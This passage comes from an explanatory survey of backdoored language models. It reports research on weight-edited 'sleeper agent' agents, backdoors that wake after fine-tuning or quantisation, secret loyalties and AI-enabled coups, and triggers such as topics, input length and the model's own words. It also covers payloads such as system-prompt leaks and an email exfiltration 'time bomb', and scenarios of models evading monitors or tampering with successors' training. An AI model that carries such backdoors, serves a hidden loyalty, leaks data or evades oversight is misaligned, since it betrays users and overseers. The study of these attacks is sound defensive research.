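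Zeng and colleagues rewrote dormant neurons near the model's output. The rewritten neurons stay almost inactive until the trigger appears, and then each one makes one token of the payload the most probable next token. A longer payload therefore needs more neurons. This hardly limits the harm an agent can do, because a short command can fetch and run a much longer program.

The researchers tested the method on three open models working as agents. In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model from NVIDIA, they rewrote seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer. When they used 23 recorded agent sessions to fit the new weights, the attack success rate was at least 98.8 per cent. Using 2,405 sessions gave a rate of 99.7 per cent in one setting and disturbed the model's ordinary predictions about an eighth as much. Qwen3.6-27B was harder to backdoor. Rewriting six neurons gave a success rate of 51.0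 per cent with 23 sessions and 83.7 per cent with 2,393.

None of these tests produced a false trigger, but even a test set with 2,169 ordinary cases, as one of the Nemotron sets had, could miss a false trigger rate of one in 700.

The edited models also kept most of their ability. Zeng and colleagues tested two edited versions of Qwen3.6-27B on two sets of competition mathematics problems, and accuracy fell by at most about four percentage points. On a benchmark of 88 tasks for terminal agents, the original completed 41 and each edited version completed 37. With one attempt per task, a gap of four tasks could easily be chance. A user who had never run the original would have no reason to suspect anything.

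Zeng and colleagues caution that their success rates come from recorded sessions, in which they checked whether the model's predictions contained the whole payload. An agent that works freely might behave differently. The main tests also used one harmless payload in a fixed form, whereas real agent programs accept commands only in their own formats. When the team fitted a single edit to Qwen3.6-27B for use across many formats, the edit succeeded 74.8 per cent of the time in one agent program, 26.2 per cent in another, and 40.0 per cent in a third, whose format was missing from the fitting data.

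Zeng and colleagues say that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, autonomously discovered the core idea in February 2026. They also call this a "targeted use" of the agent, so people had presumably given it the problem. Either way, such attacks may soon require less expertise.

Microsoft has not seen any attacker use Lazarus, according to Help Net Security. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'*, Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at the security company Exabeam, said that the "framing gets ahead of the evidence", though he agreed that the research warranted preparation. His point is strongest for attacks on a company's own models, because an attacker who can write to the company's model storage has already broken in and may have simpler ways to do damage. Someone who publishes a backdoored checkpoint doesn't need to break in,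 but must still get it past any inspection of the weights. The team's own detector caught 91.4 per cent of edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 9.7 per cent of clean ones.

### Backdoors that wake after the victim customises the model

Many users fine-tune an open model for their own task or compress it to fit their hardware before using it. An adversary can plant a backdoor that works only after such a change, so the trigger does nothing when a user tests the model as downloaded.

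Let $\theta$ be the weights the adversary publishes and $C(\theta)$ the weights after the victim's change. In simplified form, the adversary wants a low value of

$$
L_{\text{benign}}(\theta) + L_{\text{malicious}}(C(\theta))
$$

The first term is low when the published model behaves normally, and the second is low when the changed model does what the adversary wants. Unlike in ordinary poisoning, the two terms apply to different weights, so the published model can respond normally even to inputs that contain the trigger. The adversary doesn't know exactly what the victim will do, so she has to train against a simulation of it.

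Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) did this in *BadBone* for image classifiers that users adapt by visual prompt learning. The user leaves the model's weights alone and learns a pattern of pixels, such as a border, that steers the model towards a new task, such as telling cars from frogs, when added to every picture. In the formula, $C$ adds this pattern to the input. The payload appears only when the input has both the learned pattern and the attacker's trigger, a small white square in one corner.

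Before customisation, the backdoored model put 0.10 per cent of marked pictures in the attacker's target class, the same as a clean model. A perfect classifier would also put 0.10 per cent there, because the test set, ImageNet, has 1,000 equally common classes. After customisation, a backdoored ResNet50, one of the networks tested, put between about 97 and 99 per cent of marked pictures in the target class on three datasets. A clean ResNet50 customised in the same way put 12.4 per cent there on one of these datasets, CIFAR-10.

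The reported accuracy figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that the trigger does nothing on its own. The backdoored ResNet50 classified 72.0 per cent of unmarked ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 76.2 per cent for the clean model. Yet Yang and colleagues report that both models misclassified 24.2 per cent of marked pictures, which would mean that adding the trigger made the backdoored model more accurate. At least one of these figures is probably wrong, which weakens the evidence that the backdoor was dormant. The lower accuracy on unmarked pictures could also alert a user who compared it with the published score.

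A user who checked only her own task would see good results from the backdoored model. After customisation, it reached 91.0 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 51.6 per cent for the clean model, because the attacker had trained it on pictures from the same dataset. When the attacker had only similar pictures from another dataset, the trigger still worked 97.6 per cent of the time on ResNet18, a smaller network, and the model was about as accurate as a clean one. With photographs of faces instead, the trigger worked 79.3 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell to 11.5 per cent, close to guessing among ten classes. The attacker therefore needs a fair idea of what the victim will use the model for. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* adds that the victim must also choose prompt learning and follow the provider's scheme for matching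 old labels to new ones. It says that researchers have no record of the attack in deployed systems.

Earlier attacks that used fine-tuning to activate a backdoor needed the victim's data or a close match for it. In *Dormant Backdoor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to plant such a backdoor without knowing the victim's task. They reasoned that most users fine-tune in similar ways, so the changes to the weights have something in common whatever the data. They simulated a few steps of fine-tuning on public pictures and trained the model so that those steps would activate the backdoor. They used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text descriptions, and the trigger was a change to the picture too faint for people to notice.

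They then fine-tuned the backdoored model on five datasets that had played no part in the attack, and did the same with an ordinary backdoor made by the BadNets method. These are the attack success rates:

| Victim's dataset | Ordinary backdoor, before fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor, after | Dormant Backdoor, before fine-tuning | Dormant Backdoor, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 91.2% | 4.5% | 0.1% | 99.2% |
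| Flowers102 | 99.5% | 20.6% | 0.1% | 99.2% |
| Food101 | 99.8% | 40.2% | 0.6% | 99.6% |
| OxfordPets | 99.4% | 57.0% | 0.1% | 99.6% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 97.9% | 63.6% | 0.2% | 99.7% |

Fine-tuning on clean data weakened the ordinary backdoor but activated the dormant one. On Caltech101, Li and colleagues varied the fine-tuning method, the learning rate and other settings, and the dormant backdoor's success rate after fine-tuning never fell below 94 per cent. Without the simulation, the trigger already worked 85 per cent of the time before any fine-tuning, so a test of the downloaded model could have exposed the backdoor.

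The claim that the attacker needs no knowledge of the task is slightly overstated. The target was always the first class in the victim's dataset, and an attacker who knew nothing about the task would presumably have to guess a category the victim would use, though this is not difficult for a common category such as dogs.

### How far the image results apply to language models

These numbers don't apply to language models. A language model's payload is usually a series of tokens instead of a single label, and people fine-tune these models on anything from legal contracts to jokes, which makes the effect of fine-tuning harder to simulate. BadBone also relies on a pattern of pixels, which has no exact equivalent in text.

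In *All-in-One* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026), a team at ETH Zurich trained language models to behave well as published but badly after users quantised, pruned or merged them, none of which involves further training. Quantising a model means storing each weight less precisely to save memory. Pruning deletes some of the weights, and merging combines them with the weights of another model. The team tested four small models, three kinds of bad behaviour and 13 methods of changing a model, which makes 156 combinations. In 137 of them (88 per cent), the changed model showed the bad behaviour at least 20 per cent of the time.

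Twenty per cent is low compared with the rates for images, but it is enough to do harm. In two of the three scenarios, the changed model needed no secret trigger. In one it complied with unsafe requests from anyone, and in the other it inserted the name of a fast-food chain into its ordinary answers. A user could discover either problem by testing the model again after compressing it, and Zhan and colleagues urge people to test models in the form they will run in. That advice helps less against a backdoor like BadBone, which still needs a trigger after the user has customised the model.

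Fine-tuning can also activate a backdoor in a language model. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) lists an attack in which the publisher prepares the weights so that a backdoor emerges once the user fine-tunes them. This is the closest counterpart to Dormant Backdoor, but we can't infer from a 99 per cent success rate on images how often such an attack would work on text.

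### Hidden loyalties

An insider or developer could also train a model to serve someone's interests more generally. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a post by the research organisation Forethought, says that a model has a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally caused it to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this. The post summarises *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026), which classifies loyalties by the range of situations that activate them and the range of actions the model can take. At the narrow end of both scales, a fixed trigger sets off a fixed action, which is an ordinary backdoor. At the broad end, the model uses its own judgement about when and how to help the actor it serves.

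*AI-enabled coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, compares a secretly loyal model to a human spy. A spy is one person, but a whole workforce of AI systems could descend from a few compromised ones. The report considers leaders of AI projects a greater risk than government officials or foreign adversaries. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) explains that senior executives and technical leads are especially well placed because they have direct access to the training systems, can bypass security and monitoring rules, and will be among the last people at their companies whose jobs AI takes over. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes the worst case, in which disloyal models would do the AI research themselves and tamper with training so that their successors inherited the loyalty.

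The evidence so far is modest. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned to favour one politician by encouraging users with extreme views to act on them, while behaving normally with everyone else. Kwon and colleagues say that experimental loyalties like this can already evade audits limited to a model's inputs and outputs. They also mention a deployed frontier model that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is troubling in a widely used product, but it doesn't show that anyone trained the model to serve that person in secret.

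Researchers who warn about these attacks also qualify their warnings. Davidson (2026), in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, thinks such attacks become potentially catastrophic only once AI systems match human experts at AI research and development. Forethought published the piece as a rough note and said it had less confidence than usual in the conclusions. Kwon and colleagues, as their title indicates, consider the threat addressable. A loyalty has to favour someone in particular, so investigators have something specific to look for.

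Another objection is that a disloyal model still has to act, and other systems can monitor its actions. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* accepts that robust monitoring could restrict such a model to subtle, low-stakes actions, but argues that an insider with access to the training process could compromise the monitor too. It cites an experiment by Bowers and others in which 32 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to backdoor a classifier used as a safeguard.

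The insider would also be taking a risk. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argues that anyone who attempts such a coup has to trust AI systems to seize power and can't easily use people to control them. If the systems turned out to have aims of their own, the insider would have made it very easy for them to take power.

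## What can act as a trigger and what it can set off

Under the BadNets definition, a trigger can be any property of the input that a model can learn to recognise. Many attacks on text models use odd strings, which a careful reader or a filter could spot. Researchers have also built triggers from topics, writing styles, dates and combinations of ordinary words. In 2026 they added input length and a word from the model's own earlier replies.

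### Strings and combinations of words

A fixed string is the simplest kind of trigger and the easiest to notice. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes a typical example, a Llama-2-7B model that repeats a short hostile sentence whenever the prompt begins with a certain string of letters and punctuation. On all other prompts, it behaves as a helpful assistant. Ordinary users never type the string, so they won't set off the backdoor by accident, but the string looks out of place in any prompt.

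A single everyday word would look natural as a trigger, but ordinary users would keep setting off the backdoor by accident. An adversary can avoid this by requiring several everyday words to appear together, as in the triggers designed to survive distillation. If two words each appear in one prompt in 1,000, independently of each other, both appear in only one prompt in a million.

*Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) also puts the trigger words in different places. Each prompt had an instruction, such as a request to name the emotion in a sentence, and an input, the sentence itself. The trigger was a pair of common adverbs, one in each part. A filter that checks the two parts separately would find only one slightly unexpected word in each.

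To teach the model this rule, the team added counter-examples that contained only one of the two words and had the correct answer. The model still produced the payload when both words appeared in the same part of the prompt, although the training data had contained no such prompt. The team therefore added counter-examples with both words in the wrong places.

With poisoned examples equal to 3 per cent of the original data, the attack success rate was 100 per cent in a backdoored LLaMA-7B and 16.5 per cent in a clean one. On prompts with incomplete or misplaced triggers, the backdoored model gave the attacker's answer at most 2.06 per cent of the time. The clean model gave it 2 to 3 per cent of the time, so most of these false triggers were probably ordinary mistakes. The attacker also added five times as many counter-examples as poisoned examples, which brought the total added to 18 per cent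 of the original data. Huang and colleagues assume the attacker runs the training herself, and an outsider would find it much harder to slip in so many examples.

### Topics, writing styles and dates

When the trigger is a topic, nobody has to insert anything into the prompt. *Lethe* (2025) classes such attacks as "triggerless", although they still depend on a condition. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, trained models to respond to a topic as if the user had added an instruction:

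$$
M(x) =
\begin{cases}
\text{response to } x \text{ followed by } p & \text{if } x \in \mathcal{X}_t \\
\text{response to } x & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

Here $\mathcal{X}_t$ is the set of prompts about the topic, and $p$ is the virtual prompt, an instruction the user never typed. In one test the topic was Joe Biden and the virtual prompt asked for a negative description of him. Yan and colleagues had another model write answers that followed the instruction. They then removed the instruction and trained Alpaca, an open model with 7 billion weights, on the questions and slanted answers.

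They replaced 520 of Alpaca's 52,000 training examples in this way and counted negative answers to 200 new questions on each topic:

| Topic | Clean model | Clean model, with the instruction in the prompt | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.0% | 11.0% | 44.5% |
| OpenAI | 6.0% | 21.0% | 72.0% |
| Abortion | 10.0% | 25.5% | 32.0% |

The backdoor was more effective than openly asking Alpaca for a negative answer, because Alpaca was poor at following that instruction. The model that wrote the poisoned answers followed it better, giving negative answers about Biden 44 per cent of the time. Yan and colleagues suspect that abortion was the hardest topic to slant because Alpaca had already been trained on so much text about it.

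Far fewer examples also had an effect. The share of negative answers about Biden was 40 per cent with 52 examples and 26 per cent with 26. Increasing the number beyond 520 made little difference, probably because some test questions asked for plain facts or his achievements and so were hard to answer negatively.

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* compares topic triggers with word triggers in more than 1,000 evaluations, assuming an adversary who builds the model and can poison any amount of the data. Topic triggers were generally better at producing negative bias. Positive bias was hard to produce with either kind, probably in part because models are often positive already. In Yan and colleagues' tests, the clean model was positive about Biden in 82.5 per cent of its answers, and a backdoor designed to make answers about him positive raised this only to 93.0 per cent.

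A writing style can act as a trigger on any topic, without any particular word. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite neutral instructions in an emotional tone, such as a hostile and urgent one, without changing the task. With 364 poisoned instructions, or 1 per cent of the training set, the attack success rate was above 98.25 per cent on their main models, which each had about 7 billion weights.

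Liu and colleagues report that no word-level cue they examined fully explains this result. The backdoor may still respond partly to something cruder than emotion, since some of their sample rewrites contain swear words and capital letters, and others garble the task. They scored how well each rewrite preserved the meaning, but when all eight versions of an instruction scored too low, they kept the best one. A hostile tone is a poor trigger for an adversary who wants the backdoor to stay hidden, because frustrated users would set it off.

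The simplest date trigger is a phrase that states the year. Liu and colleagues used one, based on the Sleeper Agents experiments, as a comparison. Such a phrase is still a fixed string, but it looks ordinary. If a company adds the current date to every prompt, as many do, the backdoor could activate for all the company's users on the same day without any action by the attacker.

A model might also infer the date from what it reads. If a prompt mentions events that happened after the model's training data ends, the model is probably already in use. Price and colleagues have studied backdoors triggered by such events. Testers can't supply news that hasn't happened yet, although they can type in a future date.

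### MetaBackdoor: the length of the input as a trigger

In May 2026, researchers from Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo showed that a trigger needn't depend on the content of the input at all. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, used the number of tokens. If $L(x)$ is the length of the input and $\tau$ a number the attacker chooses, the trigger can be any of three conditions:

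$$
L(x) \ge \tau, \qquad \tau_1 \le L(x) \le \tau_2, \qquad L(x) = \tau
$$

A model can learn such a rule because developers build in information about each token's position, from which the model can calculate the length of the text. They include this information because a language model's attention mechanism, which relates tokens to one another, can't by itself distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

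Wen and colleagues studied a backdoor triggered by texts of at least 90 tokens and found that it responds to the distances between tokens, which grow as a text gets longer. They gave the model texts of 30 to 60 tokens and changed only the tokens' position numbers. Adding the same amount to every position number had no effect, and the model gave the attacker's answer 24.2 per cent of the time, about as often as that answer was correct. Doubling the distances between the position numbers raised this to 81.7 per cent, and tripling them raised it to 100 per cent.

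The basic attack made models misclassify news articles. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned four small open models on 3,000 clean examples and 300 poisoned ones, which were ordinary texts that met the length condition but had the wrong label. The attack success rate was above 96 per cent for all three conditions. With only 90 poisoned examples, it averaged 91.4 per cent but varied by about 8.5 points between runs. A clean model chose the attacker's label 25 per cent of the time, because there were only four labels. This was a simple task, so we can't infer from it how many poisoned examples an attacker would need for the more harmful payloads below.

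Real training data will also contain some long texts with correct labels, which weaken the backdoor. Adding 100 such examples reduced the success rate to 78.1 per cent when the trigger was an exact text length, but the rate was still 94.9 per cent when the trigger was any length above a threshold.

In the next test, the payload was to reveal the system prompt, the often confidential instructions that a company gives a model before the user's first message. The backdoored model repeated the whole system prompt in every test once the input reached 67 tokens; the intended threshold was 64. It also revealed system prompts that were not in its training data, so it had learned to copy whatever system prompt it was given. All the reported rates are multiples of 5 per cent, so each may come from as few as 20 tests.

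The researchers then built what they call a "time bomb". As a conversation continues, the model's input grows, because it includes all the earlier messages. Past a certain length, the backdoored model was meant to call an email tool and send the conversation to the attacker:

| Length of conversation | Trials | Model wrote the email call with the conversation in it |
|---|---|---|
| Under 500 tokens | 100 | 1.0% |
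| 500 to 700 tokens | 46 | 37.0% |
| 700 tokens or more | 32 | 75.0% |

The 75 per cent represents 24 of 32 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be from 58 to 87 per cent. Wen and colleagues counted a trial as a success if the first 30 tokens of the email matched the conversation, which doesn't prove that the rest did. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept and didn't assume that a company's software would carry out every call. Still, the user only has to keep talking, and the attacker doesn't need access to the model after deployment.

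Fine-tuning on another task made the model leak its system prompt less often but didn't stop the leak. The team planted this backdoor with programming data, then retrained the model to classify news. It still revealed its system prompt about 40 per cent of the time when the input was long enough. Its accuracy on news was 91.55 per cent, compared with 91.68 per cent for a clean model, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the backdoor.

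A filter that removed unlikely words from the input also did little to stop the attack. At the filter's strictest setting, the attack still succeeded 90.5 per cent of the time, and it failed otherwise only because the filter had made some inputs too short to trigger the backdoor. Wen and colleagues don't claim that the backdoor is undetectable. Someone who suspected a length trigger could compare the model's answers to short and long versions of the same prompt.

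### A word from the model's own earlier reply

A trigger can also be text that the user didn't write. In Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), *The Model Plants the Trigger*, it is a word in one of the model's own replies. The attacker first asks a harmless question whose natural answer contains the word, then makes a harmful request, and the model complies instead of refusing. The trigger is part of the model's input because that input includes the earlier reply, but a filter that checks only what users type would miss it, since neither of the attacker's messages contains the word.

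The researchers chose a word that appeared in less than 0.2 per cent of exchanges in three public sets of conversations. They fine-tuned four open models on 1,000 examples each. In 50 of these examples, the model used the word in its first reply and then complied with a harmful request. Matching examples had the same questions, but the first reply lacked the word and the model refused.

Once the word had appeared, the attack succeeded 84 per cent of the time in DeepSeek-R1, 94 per cent in Llama-2 and 100 per cent in Mistral and Gemma. But the models used the word in only 22 to 60 per cent of the conversations. For Gemma, the chance that both steps worked was therefore

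$$
0.22 \times 1.00 = 0.22
$$

Zhang and colleagues report that better opening questions make a model use the word nearly every time. They used weaker questions in the main test to see what happened when the word didn't appear. Most of the conversations had only two exchanges, so it is unclear whether the trigger would still work much later. An attacker would also need a service that lets her continue a conversation.

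### Why triggers are often inexact

Backdoors often respond to inputs that only resemble the trigger. In the tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues mentioned earlier, one token of a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time in Gemma-3-270m, the smallest model, and that token could be a punctuation mark. Llama-3.1-8B often produced the payload when given three or more of the tokens. Phi-4-mini required a closer match. The researchers found no clear connection between how close the match had to be and the model's size or fine-tuning method.

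The training loss helps explain this. If every poisoned example contains all five tokens and no clean example contains any of them, each token predicts the payload as well as the whole string does. A model that responds to only one token can have the same low loss as a model that checks for all five.

Length triggers are inexact for a different reason. A model represents neighbouring positions in similar ways, so an input of 89 tokens looks much like one of 90. In the test with system prompts, where the threshold was 64 tokens, the model already revealed them 15 per cent of the time at 60. Even the trigger in the model's own reply was somewhat inexact. When Gemma did not use the trigger word after one of the opening questions, it still complied with 17 per cent of the harmful requests, compared with 1 per cent after unrelated conversations. It had probably learned to respond partly to the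 kind of question.

Some backdoors are stricter. The search method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* produced phrases that meant much the same as the Llama-2-7B model's trigger, but none of them set off the payload. This is consistent with the Gemma result, because a model may respond to pieces of a string without responding to phrases that mean the same thing. Some of Bullwinkel and colleagues' models did respond to phrases with similar meanings.

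Inexact triggers let defenders expose a backdoor without finding the whole trigger. Microsoft's scanner takes advantage of this. Ordinary users could also reveal the backdoor by activating it accidentally.

An adversary can make the trigger more exact by adding counter-examples that nearly match it but have normal responses. Responding to only part of the trigger then increases the training loss. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests, on the model GPT-J-6B, each set of counter-examples was half the size of the poisoned set. The model gave the attacker's answer on 35 per cent of prompts with a trigger word only in the instruction. This fell to 3.4 per cent when each set of counter-examples was as large as the poisoned set.

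The number of near matches grows quickly with the complexity of the trigger. A trigger with $n$ parts has

$$
2^n - 2
$$

incomplete versions that contain at least one part. That is 2 for a trigger with two parts and 30 for one with five, before counting versions with the parts in the wrong places. The attacker may not need to cover every case, but she does need more examples than the payload alone would require.

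Counter-examples can also weaken the backdoor. When Huang and colleagues raised the share of poisoned examples for LLaMA-30B from 3 to 5 per cent, along with the share of counter-examples, the success rate fell from 96.5 to 50.3 per cent. They think the model had learned too well when not to produce the payload. At 10 per cent, the success rate returned to 100 per cent. Wen and colleagues had a similar problem with a length trigger. Adding more normal examples just below the threshold reduced early activation but made the backdoor less reliable above it.

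Counter-examples matter most when an adversary combines a strong trigger with a weak one. Wen and colleagues designed a backdoor to require both a particular word and a long input. At first the model relied too heavily on the word and produced the payload even when the input was short. With extra counter-examples near the length threshold, it learned to require both.

### Kinds of payload

The simplest payload is a fixed output. In another of Huang and colleagues' tests, the model answered the user's question and then added a sentence inviting them to click a malicious link. When poisoned examples made up 10 per cent of the data, the attack worked almost every time. A fixed output, like gibberish, is easy for a model to learn, and researchers can measure it by searching for the text.

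Another kind of payload is a biased answer. In tests by Yan and colleagues, GPT-4 rated the quality of answers to questions about Biden at an average of 7.3 out of 10 for the clean model and 5.3 for the backdoored one. But when the researchers read the answers themselves, they found the bias hard to identify without checking other sources. A user who reads one answer, with nothing to compare it to, would be even less likely to notice the bias.

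A backdoor can also make a model write insecure code. Yan and colleagues used a harmless line of code as a stand-in for insecure code and trained a model to insert it into Python programs. After training on 520 poisoned examples, the model inserted the line into 39.6 per cent of Python programs and 3.0 per cent of Java programs. It solved as many of the Python test problems as the clean model, so its coding ability would not have suggested a problem.

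This payload was harder to learn than bias. It started to work only with about 260 poisoned examples, while 26 were enough to slant answers about Biden. Yan and colleagues suggest this was because the line could appear anywhere in a program and had nothing to do with the user's request. The version of Alpaca with 13 billion weights inserted the line less often than the one with 7 billion. A real security flaw would have to fit the program around it, which might make it easier or harder to plant.

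In other attacks, the trigger stops the model from refusing a harmful request. The model could already answer the request, but safety training had taught it not to. Zhang and colleagues looked for this effect inside Llama-2 by comparing 100 pairs of conversations that differed by a single word in the model's first reply. In 95 pairs, the trigger word weakened an internal signal that earlier research had linked to refusal. The average drop was about 4 per cent, so this measurement alone doesn't show how the backdoor works.

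The trigger an adversary would want depends on the payload. An adversary who wants to get past refusals makes the request herself, so she can use a rare trigger that nobody else will hit. Biased answers only influence people if ordinary users receive them, so a popular topic makes a good trigger. The email time bomb also depends on ordinary users, any of whom can trigger it by having a long conversation.

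### Why tools make a short payload more dangerous

A biased answer does harm only if someone believes it, and insecure code only if someone runs it, so a person has a chance to notice the problem first. But when a model has tools, the software around it can carry out its output immediately. The call in Wen and colleagues' experiment would have sent an email without the user writing or approving it.

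The harm also no longer depends on how much the model writes. A short command can delete a folder or, as in the Lazarus attack, fetch and run a much longer program. The command uses whatever access the model already has, so the same few tokens are harmless in a chatbot without tools but dangerous in an agent that can read a company's files and send messages.

Hu and colleagues pointed out that one successful attack on an agent can be enough. An occasional slanted answer has a limited effect on any one reader, but a single email can irreversibly expose a whole conversation. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* argues that this strengthens the case for having a person confirm a model's actions. Wen and colleagues agree that strict confirmation would make their email attack less direct, though the model could still reveal private information in its written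 answers.

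## How an adversary changes the risk of trigger-based behaviour

Every clean model has some inputs that set off unplanned strange or harmful responses. Some of these responses come from gaps in the training data, and others are side effects of training. An adversary makes this kind of behaviour more dangerous because she knows the trigger and can keep it out of every test, then use it whenever she likes.

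### Triggers that nobody planted

In a loose sense, any instruction is a trigger. In a LessWrong post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues point out that a model answers in Spanish when instructed to, and that inside the model this works rather like a backdoor. Users want this behaviour, but other triggers in clean models surprise both users and developers.

The best-known accidental triggers are glitch tokens, which are in a model's vocabulary but rarely or never appeared in its training data. They arise because developers usually build the tokeniser from a separate, smaller set of text. A username that appears often in that set can get its own token, but if it hardly appears in the model's training data, the model never learns how to handle that token. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) looked for tokens that a model almost never produced even when the prompt made them the obvious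 next token. These typically made up 0.1 to 1 per cent of the vocabulary.

Glitch tokens persist in recent models. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of them in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. In one of its examples, a user asks about an icon library whose name is a glitch token, and the model describes a fort-building game. If the user adds a space to the name, the model answers correctly. The team asked models to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies. Llama-3.1-8B failed at least one task on 17.2 per cent of its tokens, and Qwen3.8-27B did on 11.9 per cent. These figures are much higher than Land and Bartolo's, probably because the tasks are harder, and errors such as miscounting the letters in a word are not evidence of hidden behaviour.

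Automated search can find other harmful triggers. Rando and Vaiter (2026), in *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*, found meaningless strings of tokens that contained no request but made several popular safety-trained models produce harmful responses. They call these "natural backdoors". Finding them took more attempts than finding an ordinary jailbreak, which is an input that gets a model to comply with requests it was trained to refuse. The models also assigned the strings extremely low probability, so a user is very unlikely to type one by accident.

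Ordinary-looking text can also influence coding agents that nobody has backdoored. The attacks in *NameTrap* (2026) use variable names in existing code to steer such agents towards insecure code. In tests of one type of security flaw with the same agent software, the attacks' success rate ranged from 0 to 100 per cent depending on the models involved.

### CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1

One widely discussed example involves DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. That November, the US security company CrowdStrike reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) that the model wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive.

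CrowdStrike ran the open model itself, so no filter in DeepSeek's app or online service could affect the results. It compiled 50 coding tasks in 10 areas of security. To the system prompt it added a short description of whom the code was for, such as a hospital or a bank, and sometimes a place or a group. None of this information mattered to the tasks. There were 121 versions of the description, counting the one with nothing added, and CrowdStrike sent each combination of task and description five times:

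$$
50 \times 121 \times 5 = 30{,}250 \text{ prompts}
$$

Another language model scored the security of each answer from 1 to 5. A person scored 85 of the answers as a check, and the scoring model was 91 per cent accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 per cent of its answers when the prompt contained nothing sensitive, and in 27.2 per cent when the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43 per cent in relative terms, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50 per cent.

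The Tibet figure is weak evidence on its own. Each description produced 250 answers, so 27.2 per cent means 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 at the ordinary rate. If the answers were independent, a gap that large would occur by chance about 3 times in 100, so a few would be expected among the 121 descriptions CrowdStrike tested. The wider pattern is more persuasive, because the company reports significantly less secure code for mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, but it gives exact rates for only a few cases.

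DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Western models almost always wrote the code. In some cases, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a detailed plan in its reasoning, then declined in a single sentence. Since CrowdStrike used no outside filter, the refusals must come from the weights. The refusals resemble a backdoor more than the insecure code does, because one topic leads to a fixed response.

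CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to explain the insecure code, but thinks DeepSeek probably did not train the model to produce it. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have trained the model to comply. CrowdStrike thinks this training could have taught the model to associate certain groups with negative traits, and that this association could have spread to unrelated work. Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment.

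Others read the result less cautiously. FDD, a US think tank, titled its 2025 summary *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias*, although CrowdStrike had called deliberate training unlikely. A figure in press coverage of the tests that September fits CrowdStrike's explanation better. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports that 42.1 per cent of answers had flaws when the code was for the Islamic State, while The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* gives an ordinary rate of about 23 per cent. A model that works worse for groups it associates with bad things would behave this way without anyone intending it. However, China also bans the Islamic State, so the figure doesn't rule out intent.

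The LessWrong user gersonkroiz informally tried to reproduce the finding in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, but did not find the effect in several versions of the tasks and the judge. This was a weak test, because in at least one version the judge marked 85 per cent of ordinary answers as vulnerable, which left little room for the rate to rise. gersonkroiz also notes that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its design.

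Adding context to a prompt doesn't always affect the security of the code a model writes. *SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) compared neutral coding prompts with prompts that mentioned industries such as health care or nuclear power. Across six models, automatic scanners flagged 14.0 per cent of the programs from neutral prompts and 11.4 per cent of those with an industry context, a difference that could easily be chance. The study did not test politically sensitive words. Its results suggest that CrowdStrike's effect, if real, comes from something about the particular subjects CrowdStrike tested and not from extra context in general.

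CrowdStrike found the pattern because it suspected that political subjects could be triggers and tested them, and it acknowledges that such biases were fairly easy to anticipate. An adversary would choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to anticipate.

### What a test without failures proves

Suppose that a model fails on a share $p$ of prompts, and that a tester draws $n$ prompts at random from the same mix that users will send. The chance that she sees no failures is

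$$
(1-p)^n
$$

If she sees none, she can rule out with 95 per cent confidence any $p$ that would make this chance smaller than 5 per cent. For large $n$, that leaves

$$
p \lesssim \frac{3}{n}
$$

After 3,000 prompts without a failure, the failure rate is therefore at most about 0.1 per cent. This is a useful guarantee for a clean model. The tester doesn't need to know in advance what might set off a failure, as long as she can recognise one. Glitch tokens and sensitive subjects count towards $p$ in proportion to how often users mention them.

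The guarantee holds only if the test prompts resemble the prompts in use, and an adversary can make sure that they don't. For a backdoored model, the failure rate is

$$
p = q\,s + (1-q)\,f
$$

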